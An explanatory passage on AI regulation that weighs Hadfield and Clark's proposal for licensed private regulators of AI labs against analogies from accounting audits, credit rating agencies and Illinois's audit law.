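Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed combining public authority with private expertise through what they call regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. It would license private regulators, which would compete to develop the best methods of achieving those outcomes. Every lab would have to hire one, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that did poor work.

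Gallagher compares this with accounting. Auditors check American companies against rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body of experts supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than by the companies themselves. She thinks audits alone would achieve little for AI, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that the company had followed it. Outside certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much the same weakness.

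Licensed regulators could pay researchers well and update their tests within weeks, which would address much of the complaint that governments are slow and ignorant. But labs would choose and pay the regulators who judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting the government assign a regulator to each lab and charging all labs a common fee.

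The government would find it harder to know which private regulators deserved their licences. Suppose one regulator approves models that carry a 1% risk of disaster each year, and a better one keeps the risk to 0.1%. Over ten years, the worse regulator has about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and the better one about 99%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish them. The government would have to judge them by near misses, by how well their tests predicted what models later did, and by occasionally repeating their work. It would need its own skilled staff for that, though fewer than if it inspected every lab directly.

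Illinois may provide some evidence, because its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside audits of the largest developers, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. But the state has not created a market of licensed regulators, and its auditors will still mostly check companies against frameworks the companies wrote.
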